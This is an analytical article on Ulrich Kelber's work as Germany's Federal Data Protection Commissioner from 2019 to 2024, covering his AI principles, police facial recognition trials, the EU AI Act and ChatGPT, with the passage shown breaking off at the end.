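# Ulrich Kelber as Germany's Federal Data Protection Commissioner (2019–2024) and his positions on AI

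## The office and the principles Kelber set for AI in 2019

Ulrich Kelber, born in 1968, is a German computer scientist and former Social Democratic politician who served as Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information from 7 January 2019 until mid-2024. The German abbreviation BfDI refers to both the commissioner and the authority. Kelber studied computer science in Bonn and began his career in AI research. He entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2000, and from 2014 to 2018 also served as parliamentary state secretary (a junior minister) at the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. He gave up his seat to become commissioner and made AI a focus of his first year in office.

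### What the BfDI can do

Germany divides data protection supervision between one federal authority, the BfDI, and those of the sixteen states. The BfDI's *27. Tätigkeitsbericht* (2019) covers the last two years of Kelber's predecessor, but Kelber signed it and submitted it to the Bundestag. The bodies it lists under BfDI supervision include 28 supreme federal authorities with their subordinate agencies, 303 jobcentres, 149 social insurance carriers and, since May 2018, all 535 tax offices. The BfDI also supervises telecommunications and postal companies. The state authorities supervise state and municipal bodies, including state police forces, and most private companies, so a Berlin start-up that sells recruitment software answers to the Berlin commissioner.

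Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the BfDI can advise, warn, order a change and in some cases fine. His inspectors may enter all of a body's offices and examine its files, stored data and programs. Sometimes he does not need to issue an order. Kelber wrote in the BfDI's *28. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (2020) that the German Patent and Trade Mark Office used to keep publishing the personal data of people whose trade mark applications had failed. When he announced that he would use his powers, the justice ministry agreed with him and told the office to stop. He wrote in the same report that he put advice first and that fines were the exception, although he imposed his first larger ones in 2019. Social law rules out fines against public authorities, and it was unclear from the statutes whether he could fine the statutory health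 insurers.

His powers over the police were much weaker. A separate EU directive covers police and criminal justice, and in that field he could mostly only issue a formal complaint (*Beanstandung*), a non-binding finding that a federal body has broken data protection law. Only the law on the Federal Criminal Police Office let him issue an order after complaining of a serious breach. He had no sanctions at all over the intelligence services. If one of them processed data unlawfully, only a court could make it stop, and only if a person affected sued, which the BfDI considered very hard in practice. Kelber thought his lack of enforcement powers over police and justice violated constitutional and European principles.

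For AI, this meant that his office was weakest where a wrong result could harm a person most. Ministries had to consult him early on bills within his remit, and Bundestag committees invited him as an expert, but nobody had to follow his advice. Much of his work on AI in 2019 was therefore persuasion.

### The Hambach Declaration

On 3 April 2019 the DSK, the conference of Germany's independent federal and state data protection authorities, met at Hambach Castle and adopted a paper on AI, the Hambach Declaration. The authorities meant to recall the Hambach Festival of 1832, where participants had called for freedom and democracy. The declaration is a joint text, but Kelber treated it as his own programme. He reprinted it in full in his activity report for 2019 and recommended that everyone who uses AI observe its seven requirements. They read as follows in the version the BfDI printed.

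1. AI must not turn people into objects. An operator may not leave a decision with legal or similarly serious effect to the machine alone, and the person affected can call for a human to step in, state their own view and contest the result.
2. AI may serve only purposes that the constitution allows, and it does not suspend the rule that data stay tied to the purpose of their collection. Any further use has to be compatible with that purpose, and training a model counts as a use.
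3. AI must be transparent, traceable and explainable. An explanation of the result is not enough; the operator also has to make clear how the decision came about and what logic was at work, for as long as the system runs.
4. AI must avoid discrimination. The operator has to assess the risks before use, with the aim of reliably ruling out even hidden discrimination, and keep watching for them afterwards.
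5. The principle of data minimisation applies. Operators may process only the personal data they need, and a check may show that fully anonymous data would do.
6. AI needs someone who answers for it. Those involved must settle and state who is responsible, and secure the system against manipulation by outsiders. As a rule they must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is an examination, before processing begins, of the risks to the people concerned and the safeguards against them.
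7. AI needs technical and organisational standards, such as pseudonymisation, the replacement of names by codes.

The DSK illustrated the fourth point with a company that had used AI to avoid human prejudice in rating job applications. The company had hired mostly men and trained the system on their successful applications. The system then rated women far lower, although the applicants' sex was not among its inputs.

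Nearly all of this was existing law. The authorities derived the requirements from the GDPR and the constitution and claimed no new powers. Their boldest reading of the law is the third requirement, because it covers the process as well as the output. In the seventh, the DSK acknowledged that no special standards for data protection in AI existed yet, and it left industry and researchers to develop them with the authorities' support. In November 2019 it published its own paper recommending technical measures.

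### Saarbrücken: judges, impact assessments and bias

Kelber (2019) applied these principles to the justice system in *Der Einzug der Künstlichen Intelligenz in die Rechtspflege*, a lecture on the arrival of AI in the courts that opened a yearly conference on computing and law in Saarbrücken on 19 September. He began by saying that a system deciding entirely on its own about right and wrong, and perhaps about a person's liberty, would be incompatible with the Basic Law, the German constitution. He cited Article 92, which entrusts judicial power to judges, and Article 104, under which only a judge may decide on a deprivation of liberty. As practical examples, he said that proceedings to jail someone until they comply with an order, and the work of bailiffs, could one day run automatically.

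The argument rules out a machine as judge but leaves nearly all other legal uses of AI open. Kelber described services that already existed. One website calculated whether a tenant's rent broke the legal cap and, for a fee, pursued the landlord, while another worked out compensation for delayed flights within moments. He suggested that legal-expenses insurers would be tempted to let AI predict the outcome of a case before they agreed to cover it. Politicians were arguing over whether only lawyers should be allowed to offer such services, and Kelber also asked who effectively checks what these platforms do with the data. He did not say how much a judge may rely on a machine's recommendation before the decision stops being the judge's, which is the harder problem for any court that adopts such software.

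Kelber thought that crudely built AI that learns from historical data tends to confirm and deepen prejudice, for instance in credit checks. He also thought an algorithm could review human decisions, which often carry unconscious prejudice, for example by checking whether the results fall fairly across different groups. Such a check requires someone to decide first what a fair distribution is, which Kelber did not discuss.

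Kelber said that the impact assessment often cannot be done adequately for a self-learning system, because even the developers usually cannot follow every step and intermediate result. Later in the lecture he went further and called the assessment "more or less completely impossible". Yet he had also told the same audience that the GDPR makes sufficiently clear what one can and must expect of such systems.

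The two statements are consistent if the first is about method and the second about aims. The GDPR would then be clear about what AI has to respect, and only the procedure for checking it in advance would fail. But the Hambach Declaration, which Kelber commended in the same lecture, normally requires the assessment for AI that handles personal data. If nobody can carry it out for a self-learning system, an operator who follows the declaration has no lawful way to run one. Kelber did not draw that conclusion. He ended by saying that the law would need to change and that supervisors and courts would have to make the GDPR's open wording more precise. This is a much weaker endorsement of the regulation than calling it sufficient.

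Kelber probably overstated the difficulty of the assessment. The GDPR requires an operator to describe the processing, assess its necessity and its risks to people, and plan safeguards, but not to reconstruct every computing step. An authority can measure how often a system errs and whom the errors harm without knowing why each one occurred, and Kelber's own proposal for reviewing human decisions relies on that kind of test. A system that keeps learning after launch is a more serious problem because an earlier assessment can become outdated, though the GDPR provides for a new review when the risk changes. His milder claim, that the assessment often cannot be done adequately, is easier to defend, and he left the stronger one out of the AI chapter of his next activity report.

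### Berlin: the charge of starving innovation

Five days later Kelber opened his authority's own symposium in Berlin, which had more than 150 participants. In *Chancen und Risiken für den datenschutzgerechten Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Kelber (2019) responded to the complaint that data protection officers kill innovation by keeping the "oil of the 21st century" artificially scarce. He granted that many forms of AI need enormous amounts of data and that personal data have considerable economic value. But he answered that oil is a bulk commodity, while personal data are information about individuals. Their value comes from that individuality, which is also the reason to protect them. He therefore saw the aim of data protection as a fair balance of interests, not the rationing of a resource.

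This works well against advertising or credit scoring, where a company wants to know about a particular person. It works less well for a model that learns to recognise tumours from thousands of scans, because the developer wants the pattern the scans share and has little interest in any single patient. The better reply in such cases is the fifth Hambach requirement, that anonymous data may suffice, though Kelber had cautioned in Saarbrücken that it is not always possible to verify that anonymisation is fully effective.

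Kelber also argued on economic grounds that Europe should be able to specialise in trustworthy AI. He said it could not copy the United States or China, which had more money and, in China's case, a state that was building a system to score its citizens' behaviour. In Saarbrücken he had compared this speciality with the growing market for ecological products. He gave no figures in either speech to support his forecast. Kelber was more guarded about the law in Berlin than he had been the week before. He called existing data protection law a solid basis, but said legislators must be able to adapt it quickly and at any time.

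### The Data Ethics Commission

Kelber sat on the Data Ethics Commission, which was about to propose such an adaptation. The federal government had set it up in July 2018, with 16 members from research, business, consumer protection and data protection, and had given it one year. Kelber and Marit Hansen, the commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, represented data protection. In October 2019 the commission delivered a report with 75 recommendations.

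Its central idea was to regulate algorithms according to the harm they can do. The commission made no distinction between AI and conventional software, on the ground that both raise the same ethical questions. The BfDI set out its five levels in the activity report for 2019:

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or little | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | For example transparency duties, a published risk assessment, audits or checks after the fact |
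| 3 | Regular or clear | In addition, for example, approval before use |
| 4 | Considerable | In addition, for example, a live interface through which supervisors monitor the system continuously |
| 5 | Unacceptable | A complete or partial ban |

This scale would run from the software in a drinks machine, which can at worst lose a customer's coin, to weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. To put the scheme into practice, the commission urged the German government to work for an EU regulation covering algorithms in all sectors, with rules on whether they are allowed and how they are designed, and on transparency and the rights of the people affected. The EU's later AI Act also sets duties by level of risk.

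Chris Köver and Ingo Dachwitz, journalists at the news site netzpolitik.org, judged the report far more ambitious than earlier guidelines. FIfF (2019), an association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, reprinted their articles in its magazine with a round-up of reactions. Industry associations warned of *Regulierungswut* (a rage for regulation) and thought the report would slow innovation. The justice minister, Christine Lambrecht, welcomed it and promised to evaluate it in detail. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, called it an overdue basis for discussion.

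In the activity report, Kelber replied that it was a mistake to believe digitalisation gains from having as few rules as possible. He argued that law has accompanied new technology to protect the public since the nineteenth century at the latest, and gave workplace safety and the construction rules for motor vehicles as examples. The comparison shows that industries can thrive under regulation. It does not show that requiring approval before use, from the third level up, would be worth the cost and delay, and this is the part of the scheme that would affect companies most. Two other facts count against the charge of rage. The lowest level carries no special duties, and the commission, which included members from business, adopted the report unanimously.

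### The principle of explainability

Kelber reported directly to the Bundestag, not through the government. According to the official print, the Bundestag received his activity report for 2019, the BfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2019 zum Datenschutz* (2020), on 17 June 2020. Its first recommendation was to write a "principle of explainability" into law and to observe the Hambach requirements wherever AI is used. Kelber did not define the principle separately but referred readers to the chapters on the Hambach Declaration and on AI, so its content has to come from the third Hambach requirement.

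A jobcentre that used a learning system to pick out benefit claims for closer checks, for example, would have to tell claimants in terms they can understand how the system processes their data and, where relevant, what data it was trained on. Staff would need to be able to explain which circumstances led to a claim's selection and how, and to update that explanation as the system changed. A risk score alone would not satisfy the principle. If the jobcentre could not provide such an explanation, it would have to use a simpler system or none at all.

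The Data Ethics Commission's proposals suggest why this principle needed a new statute even though the DSK had already derived it from the GDPR. The commission wanted a duty to inform people whenever an algorithm profiles them, even if a human makes the decision. In the jobcentre a caseworker still decides, so an operator could argue that the GDPR's special rules on automated decisions do not apply. An express principle would rule out that argument, but it would not settle how exact an explanation has to be when, as Kelber had said in Saarbrücken, the developers themselves cannot follow every step.

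After the police trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the BfDI used the same list of recommendations to advise against any video surveillance with biometric facial recognition in public spaces.

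## Facial recognition and AI in police work and federal administration, 2019 to 2024

Kelber's advice against facial recognition in public spaces went back to a police trial that began before he took office. The interior ministry, the Federal Police (who guard stations, airports and borders), the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the railway company Deutsche Bahn had agreed to test "intelligent" video analysis at Berlin's Südkreuz station.

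### The Südkreuz trial

The first part ran from August 2017 to July 2018 and tested facial recognition. Programs from three manufacturers compared faces in live camera footage with a database of volunteers, who numbered 312 at the start. The volunteers carried transponders, which helped the police check whether reported matches were correct. The database held good-quality photographs for the first six months, then pictures from the station's own cameras for the next six, to test whether the software also worked with wanted photos of poorer quality.

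The interior ministry published the Federal Police's report in October 2018, and members of the Left Party questioned the government about it. *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018) contains the figures they quoted and the government's answers. On average, 106,000 people passed through the station each day, and the test cameras filmed about 26,000 of them. The last two columns of the table are these two numbers multiplied by the published false-alarm rates.

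| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day, 26,000 people | False alarms a day, 106,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, three systems combined | 76.7% | 0.67% | about 174 | about 710 |
| Second phase, alarm if any system reports a match | over 80% | 0.34% | about 88 | about 360 |
| Second phase, alarm only if all three agree | about two thirds | 0.00018% | one in three weeks | one in five days |

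At the first phase's rate, cameras covering the whole station would wrongly report about 710 people a day as wanted. The Federal Police's own estimate for the "any system" setting was higher, at 1,020 false alarms a day from 15 cameras and only 15,000 people, presumably because the software checks a traveller again at each camera. Even at the second phase's lower rate, most alarms would be false. If ten wanted people walked past the test cameras in a day, the software would find about eight of them and wrongly report 88 other people.

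The Federal Police nevertheless concluded that two of the three systems were fit for police use and that the technology could be of considerable use to them. The ministry pointed out that people who watch monitors lose concentration after 20 minutes. The software would only raise an alarm, and an officer would then compare the pictures and decide what to do. The ministry wrote that nothing further would happen to the person if the officer saw that the match was wrong. One officer could probably cope with 88 alarms a day, or one every 16 minutes. But the ministry's case depended on officers recognising false alarms, and it had no evidence that they would, because the trial had not tested this.

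In the BfDI's activity report for 2019, Kelber expressed fundamental reservations about the test method and therefore about the value of the results. He also considered the rate of false matches far too high for widespread use and held that no law allowed the police to analyse video biometrically.

He did not specify the method's flaws there, but several possible ones appear in the parliamentary questions. In the second phase, the systems had to recognise people from pictures taken by the same cameras. The police did not measure whether the software made more mistakes with darker skin, and they could not inspect the algorithms because the manufacturers treated them as trade secrets. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, accused the police of embellishing the results.

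The police had a better answer on the error rate than Kelber acknowledged. If an alarm sounds only when all three systems agree, false alarms nearly disappear and the police still find about two-thirds of the wanted people. Kelber did not discuss this setting in his report. The figures may well be too favourable, because they come from the second phase and because a longer list of wanted people would give the software more chances to mistake someone for a person on it. But they show that the number of false alarms depends partly on how many wanted people the police are willing to miss.

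The legal dispute was over whether facial recognition software interferes with basic rights more than an ordinary camera does. The ministry relied on section 27 of the Federal Police Act, which covers automatic cameras, and saw little interference beyond that of conventional video surveillance. The volunteers had consented, and the police had deleted the personal data in time, but the software also had to measure the faces of other passers-by before it could rule them out. Kelber regarded analysing such data and comparing it with a database as a separate and serious interference. The parliamentary group of the liberal FDP agreed, citing the Bundestag's research service (FDP-Fraktion, 2020).

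More broadly, Kelber argued that a law that at first allowed facial recognition only within narrow limits could lead step by step to the surveillance of the population. Digital cameras were already everywhere, he wrote, so the raw material for surveillance existed, and experience had shown that legal limits on access to data often fall away one after another. He wanted a broad public debate first, because he did not see the technology as just one more police tool.

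He named no law that had been gradually expanded in this way, so readers have to take his word for it. The argument still matters more than the other three because it is the only one that would count against an accurate system with a proper statute behind it. His formal recommendation to forgo the technology cited only the error rate and the missing legal basis, problems that better software and a new law from the Bundestag could remove.

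The second part of the trial began on 18 June 2019 and tested whether software could recognise certain situations. Actors and others simulated a person lying on the ground, abandoned luggage, crowds and people entering closed areas, and the software was supposed to alert the control rooms of the railway and the Federal Police. According to the manufacturers, facial recognition was switched off. This time Kelber could advise before the start. The organisers had wanted to include the entire station on test days, but he got them to confine the test to marked-off areas and to put up more and better-placed signs. The changes were modest, but they meant that passengers who stayed out of those areas were not included without their consent.

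### The Federal Police bill and the search of stored photos

A ministry draft that became public in December 2019 would have given the Federal Police the missing legal basis. In January, an alliance of civil society groups demanded a ban on automated facial recognition. According to FIfF's *Bündnis fordert Verbot automatisierter Gesichtserkennung* (2020), the plan covered 135 stations and 14 airports. The interior minister, Horst Seehofer, soon removed the clause from the bill, a move that the FDP's *Mehr Überwachung führt nicht zu mehr Sicherheit* (2020) welcomed on 24 January. Kelber's printed recommendation did not reach the Bundestag until June, so it cannot have prompted Seehofer's decision. The ministry still thought that section 27 allowed the automatic evaluation of camera images, according to Statewatch's *German authorities improve face recognition*.

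Meanwhile the police were making more use of a different form of facial recognition, in which investigators compare a picture of an unknown suspect with stored police photographs. Monroy's *INPOL-Datei* reports about 54,000 such searches in 2019, against 5.8 million photographs of 3.65 million people. These searches identified more than 2,100 people, twice as many as the year before. The number of searches rose to 76,535 in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *German police face biometrics use increasing rapidly, report shows*. Kelber's recommendation did not cover these searches, because it concerned video surveillance of public spaces.

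### The consultation of 2021–22 and the industry's reply

Kelber tried to start the public debate himself. The news item *KI zur Strafverfolgung und Gefahrenabwehr* (2021) reported that on 30 September 2021 he opened a consultation on AI in law enforcement and the prevention of danger. He published the responses in spring 2022 with his own assessment of the facts and the law. IAPP's *BfDI publishes report on AI, calls for legislative review* (2022) quoted his conclusion: "AI is being used without fundamental legal questions being answered." He also demanded that data protection authorities be able to examine police AI comprehensively.

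In the BfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2022*, Kelber wrote that the respondents largely agreed that the subject urgently needed public discussion and called for a differentiated approach. These points are general enough that a police force and a civil rights group could accept both and still disagree about every actual system.

Kelber asked the legislature to appoint an interdisciplinary expert commission to establish, from evidence, which AI the police use and what it does. At his suggestion, the DSK told its working group on security to survey current practice. The data protection authorities themselves still needed such a survey, which supports his complaint that the technology had developed faster than the law.

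The industry association Bitkom thought the debate was causing delay, and its paper *KI in der Polizei* (2023) described ethics and data protection as an alibi for slow work. It argued that the police cannot keep hiring, since Germany's working-age population will shrink over the next 15 years while the amount of data grows. The police of Lower Saxony alone stored about 7.5 petabytes. Software can sort such material, for instance when investigating child abuse or comparing shoe prints. Bitkom also claimed that this benefits basic rights, because officers no longer have to look through irrelevant private data.

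The last point is fair where the police have already seized a suspect's hard drive, but it does not help a passer-by at a station, whose data the police would not otherwise examine. Bitkom itself conceded that a search can interfere with a person's rights even if it finds nothing and the police delete the data at once, and that systems which scan many people without suspicion interfere especially deeply. It also accepted that police AI needs a legal framework. Its main disagreement with Kelber was over whether an overall survey should come before legislation. Kelber wanted one, while Bitkom thought a comprehensive ethical review impractical and wanted to examine each use separately. Bitkom's method is quicker, but nobody would then examine what several harmless-looking systems can do together.

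Both sides were careless with accuracy figures. Bitkom praised trained systems for being more than 90% accurate in tasks such as recognising images, but at a station as busy as Südkreuz, even a false-alarm rate below 1% can mean hundreds of false alarms a day. Kelber made the opposite mistake when he criticised an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. He wrote that some of the technologies had error rates of up to 12%, so up to 240 million of WhatsApp's two billion users could face false accusations. He treated an error rate for pieces of content as the share of users the software would accuse. The number of false accusations depends on how many messages the software scans and how often it flags a harmless one, and neither can be worked out from the 12% figure alone.

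### Stored faces as test material

In 2019 the BKA wanted to know whether products on the market were better than its own facial recognition system. It commissioned the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics Research to compare four of them. According to Fraunhofer IGD's *Evaluierungsbericht IGD-EB-2019-01* (2019), each search returned a list of 100 candidates, which forensic experts are then supposed to check. The BKA supplied about 4.8 million frontal pictures of some 3 million people from INPOL-Z, the central police database.

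The test became known in 2021 through a freedom of information request by Matthias Marx, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club. Marx also wrote to Kelber's authority in April 2021 but received no answer until July 2023, a delay the authority attributed to an office error. The reply, the BfDI's *Datenschutz beim Bundeskriminalamt (BKA)* (2023), stated that faces used to identify people are specially protected data, which the police may process only with a statutory basis or the person's consent. The authority saw no such basis for software tests and had told the BKA so.

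The BKA disagreed, and a spokesperson argued in heise online's *BKA on software tests with millions of police photos* that the police need modern facial recognition and must avoid wrong matches. According to heise online's *Biometric tests with police data*, the BKA also assured the authority that the pictures had stayed in the BKA's possession and that Fraunhofer's staff could not view them. Kelber did not intervene, which Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges German police misusing facial recognition images for system tests* attributed to the BKA's assurance that it had kept control of the data. Janik Besendorf, whose picture had entered the database after a trespassing charge in 2018, filed a complaint that also failed, and he later sued.

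The assurance concerns security, but the objection was that the BKA had no right to use the pictures for this purpose, however well it guarded them. If Kelber read the law correctly, the complaint deserved more than a statement of concern. But the test was long over, which left little to stop, and his powers over the police were weak. In May 2022 the European Commission had opened proceedings against Germany for failing to give its data protection authorities effective powers in this field. The interior ministry even disputed that he could order the BKA to delete unlawfully processed data.

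He did use that power against another BKA database. It held data that police forces across Germany had obtained from mobile phone masts, including phone numbers, device numbers, locations and the time and length of calls. The ministry justified the storage and the automatic comparison with general clauses in the law on the BKA. Kelber considered the comparison as serious as a dragnet search, which a general clause cannot justify, and ordered the BKA to shut the database down. As of April 2024, a lawsuit against the order was pending before the administrative court in Cologne.

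### Police data analysis and the ruling of February 2023

Kelber objected to a much larger system for the same reason. In 2022 the Bavarian criminal police chose software from the American company Palantir and negotiated a contract that other German forces could join. Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia already used Palantir products. The Bavarian version, called VeRA, brings together databases that the police keep for different purposes and searches them for connections. An investigator could look for links between a suspect, a vehicle and earlier cases without opening each database in turn. The police can also connect outside sources such as the residents' register.

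On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws of Hesse and Hamburg allowing automated police data analysis did not set adequate thresholds and limits, but it did not forbid the technology. It held that such analysis can interfere with a person's rights twice, by using data beyond its original purpose and by producing new knowledge. The severity of the interference depends mainly on the kind and amount of data and on the method. The more severe it is, the higher the threshold that the legislature itself must set.

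The federal interior ministry at first showed interest in VeRA, then decided against it. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, asked the Bundestag to have this decision reversed, and Kelber testified on their motion on 22 April 2024. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 74. Sitzung* (2024) contains his testimony and written statement. He called the ruling a toolbox for legislators and said they had not yet used it at federal level. Neither the BKA nor the Federal Police could therefore lawfully run VeRA.

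His main concern was the people in the databases. Police files also cover victims, witnesses and people who report crimes, and may include an interview with the victim of a sexual offence. Many suspects remain on file after an acquittal. A law would have to specify which of these data the software may use, and whether it may add material from social networks, intelligence services or bugged homes. Under Kelber's principle of explainability, it would also have to address how far people can follow the algorithm's analysis. He called AI a conservative technology because it repeats the patterns it finds. If the police have recorded some groups or districts more often than others, the software is likely to present that imbalance as a connection.

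Kelber was less convincing on whether the police needed the software. He said this was not for his authority to judge, but argued that existing case-management systems already find links between crimes and suspects. He added that VeRA's strength, combining very different databases, would no longer be needed once federal and state police shared the single "data house" they were building. In his activity report for 2019, however, he had given the ministry's time frame for the project's final stage as more than ten years. The ministry had stopped inviting him to meetings on the project after he criticised an early test, and only later promised to involve him regularly.

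Dirk Peglow, who chairs the detectives' union BDK, illustrated the gap for the committee with the example of a young officer who went home wondering whether she had missed a clue that could have freed a child from abuse. BDK's *Bundes-VeRA* (2024) called the ministry's decision astonishing and warned of considerable effects on the police's ability to analyse data. Peglow's examples make a good case for better software, but they do not answer the legal objection, since the court's requirements apply to any product that does the same job. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor who also testified, agreed with Kelber that only the legislature can decide which data and methods to allow, and added that it should do so before the police choose between buying and building software. A later paper of the Deutscher Bundestag proposes such powers for both federal forces, along with a legal basis for testing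 and training their AI.

### The Berlin Group's paper of June 2024

Near the end of his term, Kelber returned to facial recognition as chair of the Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection in technology with members from supervisory authorities, governments, research and civil society. The BfDI's *Berlin Group adopts working paper on facial recognition technology* (2024) announced a paper on how companies and public bodies use facial recognition, with practical recommendations for doing so lawfully. The group rejected software that claims to read emotions or character from a face, because it is inaccurate and very likely to discriminate. It held that other uses can be both privacy-friendly and user-friendly. Kelber mentioned passport control at airports as an example of the technology's spread.

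This is consistent with his earlier refusal, which applied to video surveillance in public spaces. Travellers at passport control know they are being checked, and the software compares each face with only one document. At a station, it scans every passer-by, mostly without their knowledge, and compares each face with a whole list, so false alarms add up.

On public spaces, the announcement is milder than Kelber's 2020 advice. He spoke of high risks and the need to define limits, but did not call for a ban. The mixed membership probably explains much of this, because a text acceptable to government agencies and campaigners from all regions will seldom go as far as one commissioner's own recommendation. His position in his own reports had not changed. In 2022 he took a leading part in drafting European guidelines on police facial recognition, and he expressly supported their renewed call for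 a general ban on remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces.

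## The AI Act, generative AI and scoring, 2021 to 2024

Kelber and his European colleagues had first put their demand for a general ban to the EU's lawmakers in June 2021, in response to the draft AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed on 21 April. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, commented on the draft jointly with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions.

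On 22 June 2021, Kelber issued a press release on the joint opinion of the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor on the proposed AI Act. Thuringia's data protection authority (TLfDI) included it in its notice *Künstliche Intelligenz muss dem Menschen dienen* ("AI must serve people"). Kelber had argued on the Board for a ban on AI that does not respect human personality and dignity, and he wanted no AI in a "grey area" of fundamental rights. He added that lawmakers still had to settle how the Act would fit with the GDPR and who would enforce it.

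### Bans and supervisors in the AI Act

The table compares the main bans proposed in EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) with Article 5 of the final Act.

| Use of AI | Demand in June 2021 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising people in public spaces by face, gait, voice or other features | Ban for all users and purposes, live or afterwards | Ban on live identification for law enforcement, with exceptions |
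| Sorting people by biometric data | Ban on sorting by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation and similar grounds | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and some other traits, but not gender |
| Inferring emotions | Ban, except for uses such as health and research | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Social scoring | Ban for authorities and companies | Ban for both, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages |
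| Predicting whether a person will offend | Ban | Ban if the prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits |

The authorities got the least of what they wanted on facial recognition. The Commission had wanted to ban only live identification by the police, with exceptions. The EDPB and EDPS objected that searching footage of a political protest afterwards also deters people from attending, and that private security firms can threaten privacy just as much as the police. They also expected there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running the system continuously.

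These objections, unlike Kelber's formal recommendation after the Südkreuz trial, would apply even to accurate software authorized by statute. The objection about the number of suspects is weaker against a narrow exception, such as a one-day search for one kidnapped child. According to heise online's *Data protection amendment*, the final Act requires limits on time and place, and it allows live identification to find kidnapping victims or prevent a specific terrorist threat. But the Act also lets police search for suspects in a list of serious crimes, and at a large station there may always be such a suspect to look for.

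For a while the German government sided with Kelber. Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition* reported in November 2021 that the new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats wanted European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. The European Parliament also wanted a general ban at first, but the member states collectively opposed it. The Act does let each country adopt stricter rules.

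The data protection authorities wanted every member state to make them the national supervisors for AI, because they already applied the GDPR to AI systems and knew how to assess risks to fundamental rights. Companies and citizens would also have a single office to deal with. These reasons are persuasive for software that rates job applicants, but the Act also covers AI that controls a machine and handles no personal data, and they are less persuasive there.

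The final Act leaves the choice to the member states, except for high-risk AI in fields such as policing, border control and the courts. In those fields, they must appoint a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. Germany had not chosen when Kelber left office.

### ChatGPT and the limits of his remit

The Commission's proposal, written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. A chatbot fits badly into such a scheme because the same system can draft a letter, summarise a medical report or make claims about a stranger.

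Italy's data protection authority was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT. It had the service blocked at the end of March 2023, after a leak exposed users' conversations and payment details. According to the parliamentary question reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2023), the authority also objected to the weak protection of minors and could not establish exactly what user data OpenAI collected. The service returned about four weeks later with changes to its age checks.

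The Jerusalem Post, citing the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, quoted Kelber in April as saying that a block was possible in Germany "in principle" but would be up to the states. He announced no plans for one. Germany had asked Italy for more information.

Kelber could not have ordered a block on ChatGPT himself, because OpenAI was not one of the telecommunications or postal companies under his supervision. If someone in Erfurt complained about ChatGPT, the case would go to Thuringia's data protection authority (TLfDI), which confirmed in its *ChatGPT* (2023) that examining the service was a task for the states. If a federal agency gave the chatbot to its staff, Kelber could examine how the agency used it, but he would still have no power over OpenAI.

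A foreign company with a headquarters in the EU normally deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. OpenAI had no EU headquarters in spring 2023, so each authority was responsible for its own territory. The German state authorities were still examining ChatGPT that November. The law firm Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2023) explained that even a move to Ireland would not end their review, because the review concerned the service's past and present condition.

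This division of work can weaken enforcement. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club gave an example at a Bundestag hearing on data protection law, recorded in *Wortprotokoll der 80. Sitzung* (2024). He had complained in Hamburg about Clearview AI, an American search engine for faces. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and Britain fined the company heavily. Hamburg's authority did not, and Marx said this was partly because it was afraid to issue a penalty for Hamburg alone.

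### The statement of May 2023

Kelber could still advise parliament. The Bundestag's digital committee sent 18 questions to the experts for its hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023. BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023), dated 22 May, contains his answers. He declined to answer seven questions because they were outside his remit, including one about what would come after chatbots, such as AI agents.

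Kelber's starting point was that data protection law applies as soon as anyone processes personal data to develop, train or use an AI system. A developer therefore needs a legal basis as soon as it collects web pages that name people. The same applies to an employee who pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot, and he wanted employers to train their staff accordingly.

Kelber thought separate rules for foundation models, the large models that others build applications on, could make sense. The GDPR already assigns different duties to a company that decides why and how to process data and a contractor that processes data on its behalf, so that each can fulfil its own. He wanted a similar division in the AI Act to prevent gaps between the developer of a model and the companies that use it.

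The committee also asked whether the Act should copy the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts the heaviest duties on the platforms with the most users. Kelber preferred to regulate by risk. He wrote that only months earlier, many people had assumed a few rich corporations would control powerful generative AI, but that free and open models were already disproving this in some fields. A rule tied to company size would therefore soon miss systems it was meant to cover.

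That is a good argument against relying on size alone, but a foundation model has no single use whose risk a regulator could assess. To address this, Kelber proposed a compulsory standard label listing the uses a developer expects and those it rules out, especially where the model might process health data or criminal records. Such a label helps honest buyers but does little about open models, which Kelber had cited, because their developers cannot control how people use downloaded copies.

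He also wanted developers to disclose where their training data came from and how they had filtered it. In his view, these choices shape a model's "worldview" and are a hidden form of content moderation. He pointed out that even democracies disagree about sexuality, violence, history and the meaning of personal data. Such disclosure is easier to provide than the explainability he also called for, because a developer can record which sources it used even if nobody can trace how the model arrived at a particular answer. For the same reason, a person affected by that answer learns much less from the disclosure than from an explanation.

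### Correcting a false statement

Kelber's most practical proposal concerned responsibility. He wanted clear rules, backed by sanctions, on who must answer for a foundation model, and he wanted people to be able to enforce their rights through the company they actually deal with. Suppose a recruitment app's chatbot falsely describes a teacher in Kassel as a convicted fraudster. A small company runs the app on a model from a large developer. Under Kelber's proposal, her request could go through these steps:

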